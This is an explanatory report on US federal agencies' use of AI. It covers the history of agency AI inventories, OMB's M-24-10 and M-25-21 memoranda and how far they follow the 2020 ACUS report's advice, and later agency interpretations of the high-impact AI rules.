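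Some agencies are still catching up with the basic requirement to publish an inventory. In the 2022 Stanford paper, the Small Business Administration was among the agencies that were known to use AI but had no public inventory. It posted its first in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). That September, its inspector general reported that the list omitted a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the project was high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed, although the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The agency accepted a recommendation to set up a process for collecting all its use cases.

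### Why 157 and 3,611 are not comparable

The 2020 survey found 157 use cases and the 2025 inventory lists 3,611, which is 23 times as many. It would be easy to conclude that federal AI grew 23-fold in six years. The counts in between already suggest caution:

| Period | Use cases | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 157 | Machine learning found by web searches at 142 agencies |
| Fiscal year 2022 | About 1,200 | Inventories of 20 large civilian agencies, examined by GAO |
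| 2023 | About 720 | 21 agencies, calculated from the fivefold increase to 2025 that Brookings reports |
| 2024 | About 2,130 | Total implied by the Brookings percentages |
| 2025 | 3,611 | Individual entries, excluding common commercial uses reported together |

Federal AI probably appeared to shrink by 40% between 2022 and 2023 because the auditors saw entries that agencies did not release to the public, and because agencies interpreted the instructions differently from year to year, rather than because agencies used less AI.

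The 2019 and 2025 figures differ in even more basic ways. The survey's web searches would miss an internal tool that never appeared in a press release, but the inventory should include it. The inventories also cover more than machine learning, and their rules set no minimum agency size.

The meaning of "use case" also changed. The 2020 survey covered only core functions, while the 2025 instructions cover any specific scenario in which AI advances an agency's mission, improves its decisions or benefits the public. That includes a good deal of office work. About 9% of the 2025 entries are retired systems, because agencies must list a discontinued use for one more year.

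Most of these differences inflate the later figure, but the grouped reporting of chatbots and other common software reduces it. There is no reliable way to adjust for all of them. Reporting can have a large effect, as in NASA's inventory, which grew almost 24-fold in one year with no major change in how the agency used AI. That was slightly more than the apparent government-wide growth since 2019.

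A fair comparison would repeat the original web searches at the same 142 agencies, using the same definition. Federal use of AI has almost certainly grown a lot since 2019, given the spread of chatbots alone, but these two totals don't measure that growth.

### Use of the data and passing citation

The 2022 Stanford paper by Lawrence, Cui and Ho used the survey's list of agencies known to have AI to check the inventories. Without that list, they would have had only the 76% figure and no good way to tell whether an agency without an inventory had failed to produce one or had no AI. The Senate committee's 2020 footnote only cited the survey in passing, and Christopher Walker's review for Jotwell discussed the findings without using them to test anything new.

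This makes the 2022 paper the clearest case of later research that depended on the survey. But Ho was an author of both, so the paper is better evidence that the data were useful than that officials or independent scholars used them. The list is also getting old. It can identify agencies that had AI in 2019 and still publish no inventory, but not those that adopted AI later and did not disclose it.

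## How far do the White House budget office's AI memoranda follow the Conference's advice?

OMB has issued two main memoranda on agencies' own use of AI: M-24-10 in March 2024 and its replacement, M-25-21, in April 2025. Both cover many of the subjects in ACUS's 2020 work, and both require some things that ACUS only suggested. But neither mentions ACUS or the 2020 report, and other sources explain most of the overlap at least as well. In a public comment, two of the report's authors urged OMB to adopt prospective benchmarking, the report's most distinctive proposal, but OMB left it out. They also asked for a narrower definition of risky AI, and the final wording is close to their request.

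### What M-24-10 required

OMB missed the September 2021 deadline for guidance set by the AI in Government Act of 2020. It published a draft on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which dealt broadly with AI safety and also called for rules on agencies' own use of AI. The final memorandum, Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), followed on 28 March 2024. It cites the order, the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act as its basis.

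Each agency had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, who would coordinate its use of AI, promote the technology and manage the risks. The officer could also hold another post. The 24 large agencies subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act also had to set up an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary. Within 180 days, and every two years after that until 2036, every agency had to publish the compliance plan or statement of no AI use that the 2020 Act requires.

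M-24-10 applied its strictest rules to two categories of AI. Rights-impacting AI produces an output that is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on a particular person's or organization's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Safety-impacting AI either acts directly or produces an output that is a principal basis for a decision, in ways that could seriously affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or valuable assets. The memorandum listed uses that OMB presumed to belong in each category, such as assessing asylum claims in the first and controlling a dam in the second.

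### A benefits system under the rules

In the earlier example, examiners at a benefits agency decide claims with a tool's advice. If the benefit counts as a critical service, OMB would presume the tool to be rights-impacting, because it significantly influences who is eligible. The Chief AI Officer could decide otherwise only after a documented risk assessment of the tool itself, and would have to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. The rules probably would not cover software that only turned paper forms into text.

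The agency had until 1 December 2024 to complete an impact assessment stating the tool's expected benefit (shorter waits, for example), the ways it might fail, and the quality and origin of its data. The agency would have to test the tool in conditions close to actual use. If a contractor withheld the code, the agency could feed the tool sample claims and study its answers. An office that had not helped to build the tool would then review the results. Because the tool affects rights, the agency would also have to check whether it worked less well for some demographic groups, and consult the people affected.

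Once the tool was running, the agency would have to monitor it, review it at least once a year, and train examiners to resist automation bias. It would also have to identify any decisions the tool must not make without extra human oversight, and notify claimants if using the tool led to a refusal. Where practicable, claimants could ask a person to reconsider, or opt out of the AI. An agency that could not meet the requirements would have to stop using the tool, unless OMB granted an extension of up to a year or the Chief AI Officer waived a requirement.

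These safeguards might not reveal that the tool in the example was lowering the grant rate. A test of the tool's accuracy doesn't show what examiners would have decided without its advice. The annual review might find that the grant rate had fallen, but a change in the mix of applicants could also be the cause.

### Four pieces of advice

M-24-10's testing requirement is weaker than the 2020 report's proposal for comparing AI with human decisions. Agencies had to test AI in realistic conditions, but they did not have to set aside a random share of cases for people to decide without AI. A more obvious source for the requirement is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. M-24-10 cites the framework, which calls for testing before deployment and regularly afterwards.

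M-24-10 also contains a weaker form of the report's strongest recommendation, that agencies build in-house capacity. It "strongly encouraged" agencies to prioritize hiring and training AI staff. Some public commenters wanted OMB to go further and presume that agencies would do AI work themselves whenever feasible. OMB refused, calling such a requirement "impractical and intrusive" in its published reply to comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The encouragement to hire may not have come from ACUS, since Executive Order 14110 had already started a government-wide recruitment drive.

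The draft of M-24-10 encouraged agencies to explain decisions in which AI played a meaningful part, but the final version only told them to meet their existing duties to explain. M-24-10 did require agencies to provide for appeals, which had been a general concern of ACUS's, but the wording suggests another source. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which M-24-10 cites, calls for "timely human consideration and remedy by a fallback and escalation process". M-24-10 requires "timely human consideration and potential remedy" through "a fallback and escalation system". Its opt-out "in favor of a human alternative" also matches the *Blueprint*. No phrase in M-24-10 resembles ACUS's Statement #20 as closely.

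OMB adopted the advice on human oversight and strengthened it. Statement #20 warned that staff may trust an AI tool too much, and M-24-10 required training to prevent this. Like ACUS, OMB left each agency to decide how much authority to give a machine. The NIST framework also discusses how people and AI systems should share decisions, so this match is weak evidence of influence too.

### What reached OMB

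Neither the main text of M-24-10 nor its 59 footnotes mention ACUS or the 2020 report. Many footnotes cite laws, orders and other OMB documents. But some cite non-binding guidance, including the NIST framework, the *Blueprint* and an international standard, so OMB was willing to cite the kind of advice ACUS gives.

OMB's reply to comments doesn't mention ACUS or the report either. This means very little, because the reply summarizes 208 submissions without naming any commenters.

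The White House science office (OSTP) invited comments on a planned national AI strategy in its *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). ACUS replied by letter in July 2023, about four months before OMB released its draft. The letter shows contact with the White House, but it went to a different office for a different purpose. ACUS does not appear to have commented on OMB's draft, although only a check of the full docket would settle this.

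ACUS's work reached OMB in a comment letter of 30 November 2023 from Stanford RegLab (2023). Its six signatories, writing as individuals, included Daniel Ho and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2020 report, and Gerald Ray, a former Social Security official whose work the report had praised. The letter identifies Ho and Cuéllar as leaders of the study for ACUS, cites the 2020 report several times, and links to Statement #20 in support of more resources for in-house talent. It also quotes a later ACUS recommendation that agencies with large caseloads consider using AI to find errors in their decisions.

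The letter praised the draft but argued that its safeguards covered far too much. Read literally, the signatories warned, the draft could force the Postal Service to let people opt out of the software that reads handwritten digits on mail. They proposed specific changes, several of which resemble the final text:

| Subject | Draft | Request | Final M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI's output | "a basis" for a decision | "the principal basis" | "a principal basis" |
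| Influence that triggers the presumption | "meaningfully influence" | "substantially influence" | "significantly influence" |
| Government services covered | All benefits or services | "Significant" ones, or a narrower list | "Critical" resources or services |
| Negative public feedback | Agency must consider not deploying the AI | Consider what the feedback implies | Do not use the AI if it would do more harm than good |
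| Appeals | A way to contest the AI's effects | Use existing appeals | Agencies may use existing appeals |
| Differences between demographic groups | Do not use the AI if significant ones cannot be mitigated | Allow AI that reduces existing differences | Stop if the risk of unlawful discrimination cannot be adequately mitigated |

This is the best evidence that anyone connected with the 2020 report affected OMB's text, but it is not conclusive. OMB wrote that "some commenters" found the definitions too broad, so others made the same complaint and may have suggested similar words. OMB's wording is also slightly broader than the wording requested, because a decision can have more than one principal basis.

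OMB did not adopt another of Stanford RegLab's suggestions. In its letter, RegLab argued that individual notices and appeals are poor at correcting errors that run through a whole benefits program. It suggested comparing AI-assisted decisions with a representative set made without AI, which is essentially prospective benchmarking. The suggestion reached OMB four months before the final memorandum, from two of the people who had proposed the idea to ACUS, so OMB probably knew about it when it left it out.

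### Compliance, and ACUS's later work

M-24-10 also applied to ACUS. In September 2024, ACUS posted a statement that it had found no covered AI in its work and did not expect to use any. It also runs a roundtable where officials from across the government compare experiences with AI.

ACUS had meanwhile moved from general advice to particular uses of AI. After its December 2021 recommendation on errors in adjudication, it issued recommendations on automated legal guidance for the public (2022) and algorithmic tools for reviewing old regulations (2023). In December 2024 it adopted Recommendation 2024-5, on algorithmic tools in regulatory enforcement. M-24-10 had covered enforcement less fully than benefits. For example, it did not require agencies to offer an opt-out from AI used solely to detect fraud, because suspects would opt out. More specific advice for enforcement offices therefore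 had a clear purpose, but it came nine months after M-24-10, too late to influence the memorandum.

Ho and ACUS staff then helped to check whether agencies were obeying OMB. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) draws on a search of public sources on 266 agencies up to 20 October 2024 and anonymous interviews with several Chief AI Officers. One author, Kazia Nowacki, was an attorney at ACUS, another had been an intern there, and Ho was by then a public member. The paper carries ACUS's seal, but also a disclaimer that its views are not those of ACUS or its members.

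Of the 35 large agencies examined, 30 had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI, and 33 had publicly named a Chief AI Officer. By contrast, only five of 40 agencies had published the plans that OMB required under the 2019 executive order on AI. Among all 266 agencies, however, 55 had published a plan or statement, and 80 had named an officer. Some of the rest may have complied without putting the information where the researchers could find it.

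Naming an officer did not necessarily create much new capacity. Of the 80 officers, 89% held another significant post, most often as head of information technology. Only one agency had recruited its officer from outside government. About two-thirds of agencies requested no specific funding for AI in their 2025 budgets. Agencies that requested money for their Chief AI Officers' operations sought an average of $270,000, excluding the Defense Department's far larger request. The plans were uneven. Of the 42 plans, 25 mentioned internal guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how the agency was putting safeguards for it into practice.

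### What M-25-21 changed

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10 remained in place until 3 April, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

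The new memorandum's tone is quite different, with much more about speed, cost and buying American, but it kept the Chief AI Officers, governance boards, compliance plans and inventories. It merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into a single category, high-impact AI, and kept the "principal basis" test. Agencies had a year to put the revised safeguards in place.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
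|---|---|---|
| Testing and impact assessment | Required | Required |
| Human oversight and staff training | Required | Required |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Notice to people whom an AI-assisted decision harms | Required | Dropped |
| Opting out of AI | Required where practicable | Dropped, except in some pilot projects |
| Checks for differences between demographic groups | Required | Dropped as a separate test, but agencies must address unlawful discrimination |
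| Consulting affected communities | Required | Replaced by a chance for users and the public to give feedback |
| Limited pilot projects | Covered | Exempt, subject to conditions |

M-25-21 also made it easier to treat a listed use as low-risk. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could overturn the presumption that a listed use was high-risk. Another appropriate official can now do so by notifying that officer in writing. The list is also shorter and no longer includes choosing targets for financial audits, detecting emotions or monitoring students, though such uses can still meet the general definition of high-risk.

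M-25-21 does not mention ACUS, the 2020 report or Recommendation 2024-5, which ACUS had adopted less than four months earlier. On the four points above, it mostly follows M-24-10. It moves slightly closer to the report by requiring impact assessments to compare AI's expected benefits with the agency's existing processes. But agencies still do not have to measure those benefits against a random sample of decisions made without AI.

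In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, described the new policy as a "refinement and iteration" of the old one. That seems right for the institutions and most of the safeguards. But losing the right to notice is a substantial change for someone refused a benefit, because people who don't know an agency used AI are less likely to challenge the AI's role.

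### The memorandum in late 2026

M-25-21 still appears to be in force. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added requirements for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, without ending M-25-21's rules for high-impact AI. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was applying those rules in August 2026.

The executive order of 29 September 2026 does not seem to have changed this. It replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the government's vocabulary, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the department told its staff to use the new term in emails, speeches and job titles, but exempted legal language and historical records.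 M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a 2018 statute, which an executive order cannot amend.

How agencies interpret the memorandum may now matter more than its wording. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported OPM's advice that several uses of AI in federal hiring, including evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that AI output is usually not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and logic before adopting the output. Anex-Ries objected that a tool can assess and recommend candidates, and so strongly affect who gets the job, without being subject to the safeguards. Many agencies had used reasoning similar to OPM's in their latest inventories.

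Ho and Cuéllar had wanted the phrase so that digit readers and search tools would be exempt, but it was now helping to exempt software that evaluates people. OPM's argument depends on officials forming their own judgment, and automation bias gives some reason to doubt that they always do. Prospective benchmarking could test this by measuring how much more often officials agree with a tool when they see its advice before deciding, but neither memorandum requires agencies to check whether officials judge independently.
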